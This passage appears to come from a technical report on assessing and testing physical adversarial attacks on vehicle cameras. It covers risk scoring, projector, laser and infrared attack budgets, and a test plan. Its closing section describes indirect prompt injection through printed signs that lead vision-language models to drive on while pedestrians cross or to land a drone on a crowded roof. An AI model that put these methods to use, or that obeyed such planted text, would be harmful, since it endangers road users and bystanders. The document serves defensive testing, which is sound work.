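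Small choices in the scoring can also reverse a ranking. Kühr and colleagues rated published camera attacks with the same point method but left out elapsed time and measured opportunity by the attacker's distance. Attacks with stickers or printed images received a risk score of 2 or 3, and two projector attacks received 5. One infrared attack on vehicles also scored 5, while another, built for face recognition at a range of centimetres, scored 1. If the inventor rows above also left out time, the totals would be 7 points for the sign, 11 for the projector and 14 for the infrared source, so the printed sign would be the easiest attack. The order differs mainly because Kühr and colleagues gave white-box attacks 11 points for knowledge, and many of the printed attacks were white-box. A maker should check whether an attacker really needs the model's internals before adding those points to an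 attack's score.

Breier and Hou would give no credit for resistance without evidence. Their method sorts attack steps into three groups, in which the team may argue that the product resists, must show documents, or must show test results. A published attack on a similar component moves a step from documents to tests. They designed the method for chips and debug ports, so a camera team would have to adapt the criteria, but the principle is easy to apply to cameras. The team could get credit for a test report on the production camera, but not for a supplier's description of a model as "robust".

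### Scoring methods that make physical attacks look impossible

The other two example methods in the standard are quicker and much less suitable for cameras. One looks only at how the attacker reaches the target: over a network (high feasibility), from an adjacent network (medium), locally (low) or physically (very low). The other borrows a formula from CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities:

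E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V is the route of attack, C is its complexity, P is the privileges the attacker needs, and U is whether a user has to do something. A physical route sets V at 0.20, and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91, and any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou point out that both methods therefore give every physical attack the lowest rating, whatever the product's design. With that rating, even a severe impact yields a risk of only 2.

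"Physical" may not be the right label here. In CVSS it means that the attacker has to touch or manipulate the vulnerable component, and someone with a projector never touches the car. A team could argue for "adjacent" instead, which would raise a severe risk from 2 to 4 under the first method. Neither category was designed for attacks that use light. If a company's analysis rates all its camera attacks very low, an assessor should check which method it used before relying on the result.

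### The projected pedestrian and the two safety teams

Many companies have a cybersecurity team that works to ISO/SAE 21434 and a separate team for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) that works to ISO 21448. The SOTIF team deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system perceives or decides wrongly. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sensor that can't detect an obstacle in certain lighting. The SOTIF team looks for conditions that trigger such errors, estimates the remaining risk and compares it with an acceptance criterion, for example that the function be no more dangerous than a competent human driver.

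Suppose a tester reports that the car brakes for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road. The security team may reply that nobody broke in, since the software is intact and every message is authentic, and that the model made a mistake. The SOTIF team may reply that somebody did this on purpose, and that ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats. Each reply is a reasonable reading of that team's own standard, so the finding can pass between the teams until someone closes it without resolving it.

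The company could assign such findings in three ways.

If the security team is responsible for handling physical attacks, it brings a model of the attacker, a scale for rating feasibility and a routine for tracking new publications. It often lacks driving data, a test track and the authority to change the recognition model. It may also be tempted to use a scoring method that rates the feasibility of every physical attack as very low.

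Giving these attacks to the SOTIF team assigns them to people who know when the camera fails. Some of the team's existing tests already resemble the attack, because a life-size picture of a person on a bus or a shop window can also trigger braking. But a failure rate averaged over normal driving is a poor guide to the risk during an attack. Suppose a car meets such a picture in an awkward position once every 100,000 km and brakes for one in 1,000 of them. That is one false stop in 100 million km, which a team might well accept. An attacker can choose a position in which the camera nearly always fails and show the picture to every passing car.

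Under joint ownership, the security team estimates who could carry out the attack and how easily, and the SOTIF team tests what the car does and sets the performance requirement. This takes more meetings, and shared responsibility can mean that nobody decides. Joint ownership still looks like the best of the three options, provided that one named person signs the decision and the entry stays in the threat analysis, where a type-approval authority will look for it.

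Yan and Yin argue for including adversarial examples in SOTIF work, although researchers usually treat them as a cybersecurity problem. They connect these examples to three known SOTIF problems: rare driving scenarios, system complexity, and the uncertainty of AI models that nobody can fully explain. They also propose using certain adversarial patterns as test cases that imitate bad weather or sensor faults, to help improve the design. Their proposal is a research agenda, and they note that the area has received little attention. A pattern computed to fool a model may not resemble rain or fog in the ways that matter, so a team would need to compare the two before replacing any weather tests.

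### Shared vocabularies, and a target for the supplier

Public catalogues give teams common terms for attacks they might otherwise describe differently. One is NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology last revised in 2025. It classifies attacks by when in the model's life they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Stickers and projections fall under "evasion", which means changing the input to a finished model. The catalogue helps a team check that it has considered every kind of attacker, but it contains no feasibility points and no list of attacks that a car should survive.

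MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of case studies and of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. In one technique, the attacker reaches a model through its physical surroundings, without access to its software. An analyst can combine such entries into an attack path. ATLAS does not include the likelihood of a path on a particular product, so the company has to score that itself.

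ISO/SAE PAS 8475 comes closer to that task. It adds two ideas to ISO/SAE 21434, and *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) explains both. The first is the cybersecurity assurance level, which sets how thoroughly a company must carry out its security work. *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (GlobalPlatform, 2025) describes a draft with three levels: basic, intermediate and advanced. The second is targeted attack feasibility, the feasibility rating that an attack should have once the defences are in place. Wooderson presents it as a way for a customer and a supplier to agree how strong a defence has to be.

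In the example above, a car maker could require that the projector attack be no easier than "low" for a follower. The attack currently scores 12 points, and "low" begins at 20. If the car braked hard only when its radar confirmed the pedestrian, the attacker would have to deceive both sensors. That might require several experts (8 points instead of 3) and several bespoke devices (9 instead of 4), for a total of 22. The car would then meet the target, at least until someone sold a device that could deceive both sensors.

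The maker can also reduce an attack's impact, whatever the attacker knows or can buy. A cruise control that never speeds up based on a camera reading alone makes the printed sign much less dangerous, even if the camera misreads it every time.

PAS 8475 has taken longer than planned. In December 2025, Wooderson expected publication in the first quarter of 2026. But *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026), a catalogue page from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft dated July, and Breier and Hou described the document as still under publication in October. The drafts put targeted attack feasibility in an informative annex, so a supplier has no duty to use it unless a contract requires it.

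### What companies have told researchers

Surveys suggest that many companies that use machine learning never reached this kind of detail. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, and 25 of them lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Two years later, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and found that companies that had experienced threats, or expected to be targeted, had more defences in place. People who already knew about machine-learning security also judged the threats differently from those who did not.

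A larger survey by Grosse and colleagues, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), covered 271 practitioners and compared the assumptions behind the six most studied types of attack with how companies use AI. All six could occur in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would seldom have in reality. These surveys cover many industries and all kinds of attack, so they can't show how many camera makers have analysed attacks that use stickers or projectors.

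### The case for leaving these attacks out

A maker that wants to exclude physical attacks on its camera has good arguments. Despite years of published demonstrations, there appears to be no publicly documented case in which someone injured a road user by misleading a car's camera with a sticker, projector or infrared source. Hamon and Junklewitz noted that there was no empirical support for claims about what would motivate such attackers or what they would gain. Cameras also miss real pedestrians in rain and darkness when no one is attacking them, and work on projected pedestrians takes engineers' time away from those failures.

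Anyone who wants to cause a crash also has easier ways to do it, as Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). An attacker can knock over or cover a stop sign, which requires no machine learning and always works. Signs also fall over in storms, so a car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

Breier and Hou's method includes a rule that makes this argument exact. One attack path dominates another if it can cause all the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. While the dominant path remains open, the other adds nothing to the risk. For a car without map data, stealing a stop sign dominates hiding it from the camera with a patch, because the car fails to stop either way and the theft requires a spanner but no expertise.

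Practical risks also deter attackers, who have to go to the place, may be seen there, and commit a crime in most countries. If the attack works, a driver who is watching the road can still brake or override the car. On this view, physical attacks on cameras are like bricks thrown from bridges, which car makers leave to the police rather than design against.

### Where the argument runs out

Stealing a sign is a good comparison for attacks that hide stop signs, but a poor one for most other attacks. Stealing a 30 km/h sign doesn't make a car accelerate to 80 km/h, so the theft doesn't dominate the printed cover by Breier and Hou's own definition. Throwing a dummy into the road is an alternative to projecting a pedestrian, since both can make a car brake. But the dummy stays behind as evidence and human drivers see it too, while an attacker can switch a projector off instantly.

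The five factors leave out the attacker's chance of being caught, which also matters. In *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*, Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025) judged that smashing a car's sensors is easy but so loud and obvious that it will rarely happen. Their scoring is unreliable (some totals do not match their parts), but this observation is sensible. People who would never smash a sensor may be tempted by an attack that draws less attention.

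The five factors also leave out how many cars one attack can affect. Unlike a brick, which hits one car, an altered sign can mislead every passing car with the same camera and software, and a pattern that works in one town may work wherever that model is sold. Hamon and Junklewitz found the likelihood of attacks on signs hard to estimate, but said that their analysis would change substantially if someone carried out the attack at scale against a fleet. Each published method also makes attacks easier, as the follower and buyer rows show.

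The argument relies too much on the supervising driver as a safeguard. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed what happens if a hands-off driving feature switches on in the wrong conditions. Because the driver remained responsible, the conventional analysis of electronic faults put the feature in its lowest class, with no special safety requirements. The SOTIF analysis of the same feature still found a hazard that could cause severe injuries. A robotaxi has no driver, and its passenger may be unable to brake.

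The lack of recorded attacks is evidence that they are rare, but it is weaker than it looks because some attacks are hard to detect afterwards. A projection leaves nothing for a crash investigator to find, and the car's log may show only that it detected a pedestrian and braked. People have been willing to interfere with driverless cars in other ways. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The protest caused nuisance rather than injury, and it supports Gilmer and colleagues because the protesters chose the simplest method that worked.

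Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and to stop assuming that an attacker's changes must be too small to notice. For a camera maker, this means first listing crude attacks, such as covering a sign, turning it to face the wrong road, or showing the camera a life-size photograph of a person, because a defence against computed patterns is of little use if the product fails against these.

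After that, a maker could reasonably defend against every attack that would have a major or severe impact and that a follower could carry out with public information and equipment anyone can order. In the example, the printed sign and the projector qualify once someone reproduces a method on a similar camera. The maker could retain the infrared risk for now, with a written claim that names the filter in the lens and the test that showed it works. Breier and Hou would reopen such a decision when the design changes, when a new type of attacker comes into scope, or when someone publishes an attack on a similar component. The claim should therefore also name the person who watches for those publications.

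## Testing under real lighting and projected light

A team can test a recognition model against a projected pattern by adding the pattern to image files and counting the model's errors. This is inexpensive and can cover thousands of cases overnight. But it leaves out the effects of daylight, the object's surface, the projector and the camera's exposure, which all shape what the sensor records. The test can therefore overstate or understate the pattern's effect, so the maker has to repeat the important cases with real light.

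### From the projector to the sensor

Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, wrote this path as an equation. For one point on the object, the colour that the camera records is

g = V · M(f) + b

Here f is the pattern's colour at that point, given as three numbers for red, green and blue. M is the projector's response, which is nonlinear, so doubling a number in the file does not double the light. V is a 3 × 3 matrix describing how the surface and the camera mix the projected colours, and b is the light from the surroundings. A digital test changes g directly, as if the attacker could set any pixel to any value.

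In one study, a classifier still named an object correctly when researchers projected onto it a pattern computed for image files. They then corrected the pattern for the projector's brightness response, the mixing of colours between projector and camera, and the background light. Outdoors, with a 3,600-lumen projector, the corrected pattern made a classifier read a real metal stop sign as a 30 speed limit sign. A tester who projects an uncorrected pattern and sees no error has learned little about whether the product can withstand a corrected one.

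An object's surface limits what an attacker can do with projected light. A bright red shirt is hard to attack because its red pixels are already close to the maximum, and an apple is hard because it is shiny. Fabric and rough surfaces are easier. Gnanasambandam and colleagues listed a basketball as an easy case, but five years later Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, had trouble with one whose dark areas absorbed the projected light. The object's name is evidently not enough for a test record, which should also give the colour, material and finish.

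Many road signs are retroreflective, meaning they send light back towards its source so that drivers see them in their own headlights. A projector beside the road may therefore put a lot of light on such a sign while little of it reaches the car's camera. A meter held against the sign can't detect this, so the team should also measure the sign's brightness from the camera's position.

A projector can add light but can't remove it. To make part of an object look darker, the attacker lights the whole object and then dims that part. The plain light alone could cause errors, so a fair comparison needs two controls, one with the projector off and one with it showing a uniform colour.

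The camera also adjusts to changes in light. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) projected patterns onto a stop sign and found that their camera cut its exposure from 33 to 9 milliseconds as the room became brighter. The camera also needed a few frames to settle each time the projected colour changed, so a brief flash can reach the model in colours that a steady projection never produces.

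### The light budget

Illuminance is the amount of light falling on a surface, measured in lux, or lumens per square metre. A projector that spreads 2,000 lumens over one square metre of a sign adds 2,000 lux. In daylight of 27,500 lux, this is an increase of about 7%. At dusk, when the surroundings supply 100 lux, the projector supplies twenty times as much.

Projected light dims quickly with distance. At a fixed zoom, doubling the distance doubles the width and height of the picture, so the same light covers four times the area. The table assumes a projector that fills one square metre from 5 metres away. The 400-lux column matches a figure that Lovisotto and colleagues give for sunrise or sunset on a clear day.

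| Projector to sign | Added light | Against 100 lux | Against 400 lux | Against 27,500 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2,000 lux | 20 times | 5 times | 7% |
| 10 m | 500 lux | 5 times | 1.25 times | 1.8% |
| 20 m | 125 lux | 1.25 times | 0.3 times | 0.5% |

In clear air, a sign further from the car looks no dimmer, but it covers fewer pixels, so fine detail in the pattern disappears.

Lovisotto and colleagues measured how much projected light an attack needs. They put a mid-range office projector 2 metres from a stop sign, which gave about 800 lux of white light on its surface, and computed a new pattern for each level of room light. They then filmed the sign from 1 to 12 metres away and at angles up to 30 degrees either side. The last four columns show the share of video frames in which each model missed the sign:

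| Room light | Projected light ÷ room light | YOLOv3 | Mask-RCNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 6.7 | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 2.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
| 600 lux | 1.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN are detectors, and the other two are classifiers that need a cropped image of the sign. Without an attack, all four usually recognised the sign, although Lisa-CNN made a few mistakes.

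The ratio in the second column gives a rough way to judge other projectors. At dusk, the 2,000-lumen projector in the first table reaches a ratio of 20 from 5 metres, far above the 6.7 at which the attack nearly always worked. From 10 metres the ratio is 5, which falls between the ratios in the first two rows of the results. From 20 metres it is 1.25, about the level at which three of the four models detected the sign in most frames.

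In daylight of 27,500 lux, a ratio of projected to ambient light of 6.7 would require about 183,000 lux from the projector. That is 183,000 lumens over one square metre, or 66,000 if the attacker could confine the light to a 60-centimetre square. The largest event projectors emit tens of thousands of lumens, so this kind of attack is hardly practical in full daylight. But the relevant measurement is the light on the face of the sign, and a sign in the shade of a building may receive far less than a meter shows in the open road.

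A more expensive projector lets an attacker work from further away. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that a $3,200 projector with a long lens could put 800 lux on the sign from 7.5 metres, and a $44,379 model could do so from 13 metres.

### Projector attacks before 2025

In 2020 Nassi and colleagues showed that commercial driver-assistance systems could react to ordinary pictures of people and road signs that appeared for only a fraction of a second. They tested a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver. The Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road and stopped for a road sign hidden in a digital billboard's advertisement.

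A tester can easily miss a briefly projected image. At 30 frames per second, an image shown for a tenth of a second appears in about three frames. The team has to save every frame, record when the image appeared, and vary how long it stays on.

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested their projector outdoors, on a private road shortly before sunset, with about 120 lux on the sign. They drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h with the headlights on, filming from 18 metres away until it left the picture at about 7 metres. The two sign classifiers failed throughout, and the two detectors failed in over 77% of frames. The researchers had reused patterns computed indoors at the same light level, which suggests that an attacker could prepare a set in advance and choose one to match the light at the time.

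The success rates from these experiments are outdated. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, the two sign classifiers are older, and Tesla and Mobileye have replaced much of their software since 2020. The light budget still applies because it depends on the projector and the daylight rather than on the model.

### Light that a lux meter misses

The light budget doesn't limit a laser aimed at the camera, because the laser doesn't have to outshine the daylight on an object and its beam spreads very little. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a laser with a printed patch that has no effect until the attacker aims the laser at a chosen car's camera. The laser pulses leave coloured stripes in the picture from the car's rolling-shutter camera, and the patch and stripes together mislead the model. The attack could make the model miss an object, detect one that wasn't there or assign a wrong label.

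L-HAWK had an average success rate of 91.9% from 50 metres, compared with 59% from 7 metres for an earlier patch triggered by sound. Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker owned the same model of camera as the car's and either knew which recognition models the car used or could use a transfer attack instead.

The attack improved most when the researchers measured how the laser light scattered inside a real lens. They compared frames taken just before and after the laser came on and used the differences to compute the patch, which raised the success rate from 41.8% to 94.4%. A test team that simulates the stripes with generic noise could therefore underestimate the attack's success rate by half.

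A lux meter can also miss an infrared attack. It weights light by the sensitivity of the human eye, so an infrared lamp that floods a sign adds almost nothing to the reading. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) shone such a lamp through a printed transparent film onto traffic signs. The equipment cost under $50, and people could not see the pattern. The attack depends on the camera having no infrared filter, and their main camera had none.

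The tests took place in a brightly lit basement and a car park, both with about 1,000 lux on the sign. The lamp stood 2 metres from the sign and the camera usually 4 metres, and there were ten patterns for each aim. In the car park, nine of the ten patterns meant to lower a speed limit worked, as did eight of the ten meant to raise one. All ten worked when the aim was to turn a stop sign into a speed limit or to hide a sign altogether.

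Zimmer and colleagues then drove past from 30 metres away, at 10 and 30 km/h. The attacks succeeded in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames, depending on the aim and the speed. The stationary success rates were calculated per pattern and the moving ones per frame, so comparing them doesn't show how much motion weakened the attack. Dipped headlights made no significant difference, because glare rules limit them to about 22 lux on a sign 2 metres high and 9 metres away.

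A weaker lamp worked in daylight of up to 300 lux, and a stronger one in up to 1,100 lux. Both levels are well below full daylight, but 1,100 lux is brighter than any level at which Lovisotto and colleagues tested their projector.

Timing matters with pulsed light because many cameras take several exposures in quick succession, long ones for the dark parts of the scene and short ones for the bright parts, and merge them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) picture. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) is about exploiting that merging with pulsed light.

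Average light levels are a poor guide to the risk from pulsed light. Suppose a lamp adds an average of 100 lux over a 30-millisecond frame, or 3 lux-seconds. Daylight of 27,500 lux delivers only 2.75 lux-seconds during an exposure of 0.1 milliseconds. If the lamp released all its light within that exposure, it would more than double the light reaching the sensor, although its average is under 0.4% of daylight. On a sensor that reads line by line, a single pulse would affect only a band of the picture, but a team still can't rule out pulsed attacks in daylight based on how much light a steady projector would need.

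### Recent studies with several cameras and models

Most early projector attacks worked for one model and one camera position. Two newer studies tried to remove those limits, though both used household objects indoors. In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) computed patterns against three classifiers at once and photographed ten objects from seven camera settings, with turns of up to 30 degrees and small changes in zoom. On average, 82% of attempts made a classifier mislabel the object. Against four classifiers not used to compute the patterns, 29% to 58% of attempts succeeded.

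Han and colleagues computed each pattern for 18 viewpoints, then tested it from 20 new ones. Across five scenes and three classifiers, 74.9% of attempts caused some error, but only 32% produced the label the researchers wanted. In a separate test on three other scenes, patterns succeeded 50.7% of the time when computed for a single viewpoint and 90.9% when computed for all 18. A maker that tests only single-view patterns is therefore testing against a weak attacker.

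Neither study provides much evidence about roads. In one scene, Han and colleagues kept the camera within about 75 centimetres of the object, and their method fails if the object moves even slightly. Li and colleagues did not report the room light, so nobody can work out the ratio of projected to ambient light and apply it to a street. The results matter more for warehouse robots and indoor cameras, which view objects at close range under steady light.

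### A test plan in four stages

The team should settle what to record before the first test, because it can't recover a missing light reading afterwards.

| Variable | What to record |
|---|---|
| Ambient light | Lux on the face of the target, before and after each run |
| Added light | Lux from the attacking source alone; for infrared, watts per square metre; for pulses, their length and timing |
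| Distance | Source to target and camera to target, separately |
| Angle | Of the source and of the camera |
| Speed | Measured speed over the whole approach |
| Exposure setting | Exposure time, gain, HDR mode and firmware version |
| Surface | Material, colour, finish, age, and whether it is wet |

Testers need to measure the light source's output because it can differ from the manufacturer's figures. Lovisotto and colleagues' projector was rated at a maximum of 4,000 lumens but emitted about 2,200 at its default settings.

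Simulation comes first because it is practical to simulate every combination. It should start from photographs of the real target under the real light source. Zimmer and colleagues photographed signs at 100 to 6,000 lux, with and without the infrared lamp, and fitted their simulation to the differences. When they checked it, their attack worked on all the real infrared photographs and on 88% to 94% of the simulated ones, so the simulation slightly overstated the model's robustness.

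Such a simulation can also suggest the light levels at which an attack becomes less effective. For patterns that caused other speed limits to be read as the lowest one, the simulated success rate fell from 92% at 2,000 lux to 81% at 3,000 and 41% at 4,000. The researchers had no physical results at those levels. A team should use numbers like these to choose light levels for the next stage, and never to declare the product safe.

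In **the light booth**, the production camera faces a real sign in a room where the team controls the lamps. The team raises the ambient light in steps until the attack stops working, then tests more closely around that point. The room doesn't have to be purpose-built. Lovisotto and colleagues used a lecture theatre and raised the light by moving a floodlight closer to the sign. The lamps must not flicker, or they will add their own stripes to the picture.

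The team should also keep the booth intact until it has finished the analysis. Han and colleagues took their scenes apart after collecting the data, couldn't fully rebuild them, and had to test viewpoints on new scenes.

On **the closed track** the whole vehicle moves, so the tracker and planner also run, and the team can judge an attack's success against the whole system as well as the model. Test speed also matters. Lovisotto's team drove at no more than 15 km/h and Zimmer's at no more than 30 km/h. A car covers the last 30 metres in 10.8 seconds at 10 km/h but in 1.1 seconds at 100 km/h, so a camera running at 30 frames per second captures 324 frames at the lower speed and 32 at the higher. At the higher speed an attacker has fewer chances to cause an error, but the car also has fewer frames in which to correct one, and the slow tests can't show which effect is stronger.

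**The limited road check** should involve no attack unless the authorities have closed the road. The team drives the finished product at dusk, at night and in low sun, measures the light on real signs, and logs each false or missed detection. The team can then check whether the track tests used realistic light levels and identify ordinary scenes that resemble an attack, such as an illuminated billboard or a reflection in a shop window.

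### Cutting 2,160 runs to about 700

Suppose the team chooses 4 light levels, 3 distances, 3 speeds and 2 surfaces, which makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 conditions. Repeating each condition 30 times takes 2,160 runs, and using three camera angles would raise the total to 6,480. The 30 repeats are a working figure, and the number needed depends on how small a success rate the team wants to detect.

Testing takes even longer in natural light. Each of the four light levels needs 540 runs. If the light at dusk stays near 100 lux for 20 minutes and a run takes 4 minutes, the team can do five runs an evening and needs 108 evenings for that level alone. Using a covered hall with dimmable lamps saves more time than any careful selection of test conditions.

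Software testers often use a pairwise plan, which includes every pair of settings at least once. Here, such a plan would need 12 of the 72 conditions. But an attack may work only when four settings coincide, such as low light, short range, low speed and a matt sign, and the plan has a one-in-six chance of including that combination.

Screening first is safer. The team runs all 72 conditions three times each, which takes 216 runs, and ranks them by how close the model came to an error. It then gives the 12 worst conditions 30 new runs each, for another 360. It also picks 4 of the remaining conditions at random and gives them 30 runs each, to check that the screening did not miss anything serious. This takes 696 runs in total, about a third of the full plan.

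The ranking should use the model's confidence scores as well as its final answers. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time in some condition has about a 34% chance of failing in all three runs, but a sharp fall in the confidence for "stop sign" would still give a warning. The team should also leave the screening runs out of the final success rate, because some conditions will have been chosen only because their three runs went badly by chance.

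Conditions that seem easier for the product are still worth testing, because physical tests don't always bear out that expectation. When Zimmer and colleagues hid signs with infrared light, the attack succeeded in 79.8% of frames at 10 km/h and in 85.7% at 30 km/h. They attributed such fluctuations to small differences in the driving path and to testing over several hours. A team that had tested only at 10 km/h, assuming it was the worst case, would have recorded the lower figure.

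### How a careful-looking test can mislead

A product will pass almost any projector test at noon. Lovisotto and colleagues put a sunny day at about 18,000 lux, to which their 800-lux projector would have added only 4%. A report of testing "outdoors in daylight" may therefore be accurate but leave out the darker hours when the attack works. The darkest test setting should match the darkest conditions in which the maker claims the product can operate.

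Testing from a parked car is convenient, but the camera records the sign from only one position and without motion blur. In the basement tests by Zimmer and colleagues, the attack's success rate was over 90% at almost all camera positions but dropped at a few, including one 5 metres back and 2.5 metres to the side. A tester parked at that position would have underestimated the attack, but might have overestimated its effect on a moving car if parked a metre away.

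The camera's firmware controls the exposure, the HDR merging and sometimes how fast the sensor reads its lines. The effects of laser stripes and timed pulses depend on all three. A team that tests a development camera, or last year's software, may get a result that doesn't apply to the cars being sold. The team should record the firmware version for every run and repeat the tests under the worst conditions after any update that changes the image processing.

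Reusing one pattern at every light level also makes the product look more secure than it is. A pattern computed for 120 lux works poorly at 600 lux because the projected colours look different in brighter surroundings. The tester should compute patterns for each light level, as Lovisotto and colleagues did, and try several, since patterns made the same way can differ in strength.

Without an unattacked baseline, testers can credit an attack with errors the model would have made anyway. When Lovisotto and colleagues showed their videos to Google's Vision service, they left out all frames from more than 6 metres away, because the service missed most unaltered signs at that distance. If they had kept those frames, the attack would have looked much stronger than it was. Testers should alternate baseline and attacked runs on the same evening, so that a change in the weather affects both.

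### Safety on the test site

Lasers and strong infrared lamps can injure the eye, and people don't blink or look away from infrared because they can't see it. A qualified laser safety officer should approve the set-up, using the international standards for lasers (IEC 60825-1) and lamps (IEC 62471). The set-up needs a key switch for the source, a barrier behind the target and an emergency stop within reach. Everyone nearby should know when the source is on.

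A laser beam aimed at a car's front camera also passes close to the driver's eyes. The team should run these tests with the camera mounted on a stand in an enclosed space. To learn how the car would react, the team can replay the recorded images to the car's software on a test bench, without using a laser on the track.

Tests that may cause hard braking need an empty lane behind the car, and pedestrian tests need soft dummies. The driver should know the plan, keep a foot near the pedals and have a way to cut off the automated functions. Another person should watch the track and be able to stop the car and the light source. Zimmer and colleagues limited their speed to 30 km/h for safety. A team should also start at low speeds and work up, even if that leaves gaps in the results at first.

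Tests on private land can still raise legal issues if light escapes from the site. *Lights, Camera, Attack* cites the US federal statute on the destruction of motor vehicles and two California provisions on aiming lasers, one of which concerns laser pointers and moving vehicles. A company that tests its own cars with the drivers' consent is in a very different position from an attacker, but a stray beam could still reach a passing driver or an aircraft. Before the first run, the team should get the site owner's written permission, check the lines of sight to nearby roads, and tell the local police its plans.

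## Testing systems that read text in the scene

A written sign can mislead a vision system that has recognised everything else in view correctly. The sign only has to be legible, whereas a projector attack has to work despite daylight and the camera's exposure. The systems at risk use a vision-language model to decide what to do next, as some robots, drones and experimental cars do.

In a conventional car, the recognition model can only pick a label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 30". A poster with the words "turn left" matches nothing on the list, so it has no effect. A vision-language model has no such list and bases its answer on both the picture and the developer's instructions. Nothing reliably marks which words came from the developer and which from a poster, so the model can treat the poster's words as an instruction.

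Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts the instruction in material the model reads during its task. OpenAI has acknowledged that such attacks can probably never be ruled out completely, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

### The CHAI study

The best-known test on vehicles is by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI". It covered three tasks:

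- **Drone landing.** A drone has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker's sign is on the crowded roof.
- **Driving.** DriveLM, a research system, asks a model a series of questions about six camera images and then asks what the car should do. The sign is meant to make it move while people are crossing.
- **Aerial tracking.** CloudTrack, another research system, looks for a car that fits a description, and the attacker labels a civilian car as a police car.

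The street scenes were real photographs and the drone scenes came from simulators. The researchers tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller InternVL2.5 8B. Their software searched for phrases and colours that worked across several images of a scene.

The paper's introduction gives success rates of 95.5% for tracking, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for landing. The results table in the current version has 92.0%, 81.8% and 72.8% for GPT-4o. Those rates are for the images used to design the signs. The rates on new images are a better guide to what an attacker could achieve:

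| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

With no sign present, InternVL gave the driving answer the attacker wanted in a third of cases, and the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points.

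UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that a sign's wording made the most difference, but its appearance could also decide the result. DriveLM stopped for pedestrians when a sign read "Go Onward" or "Proceed". When the researchers changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign, DriveLM chose to drive on, for reasons they do not yet know. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders may not understand a sign that affects the model.

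Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and tested them on a small robot car in a university corridor. With GPT-4o, the attacker's command succeeded 87.8% of the time when the sign was on another robot vehicle and 92.5% when it stood nearby, compared with 4.3% without a sign. The rates for InternVL were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. When they measured the baseline, they removed the objects that carried the signs as well, so the differences include any effect of the objects themselves.

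None of this shows that a sign can take over a production car. The study assumed that the attacker knew the developer's instructions to the model and could test signs on the same model beforehand. Both models were general-purpose, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026), Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, said that the attack would matter only if a car relied solely on such a model. An unnamed source at a self-driving company said that no production car yet does. Both have an interest in saying so, but no published test appears to show written text taking control of a commercial car, drone or robot.

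### Robots and smart glasses in 2026

Later studies tested more models, and their results vary widely. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who cannot query the system and does not know what its user has asked. Across ten models, the paper reports success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation and over 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera. It also reports that a model is more likely to follow text that addresses it by the name its developer gave it. A company that prints its robot's name on the casing should include text using that name in its tests.

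Smart glasses can give a blind user dangerous advice. For *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took over 200 photographs with Meta glasses and ran them through 12 general-purpose models, but not the glasses' own assistant. In one test, a note near a staircase carried an instruction to describe the way ahead as flat. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% for two models to 100% for two others. These figures need some caution because the paper's abstract gives 60% as the highest real-world rate. Distance affected the success rate more than lighting or angle did. For the most vulnerable model, the average rate across all the tasks fell from 67% at 1 metre to 29% at 2.5 metres.

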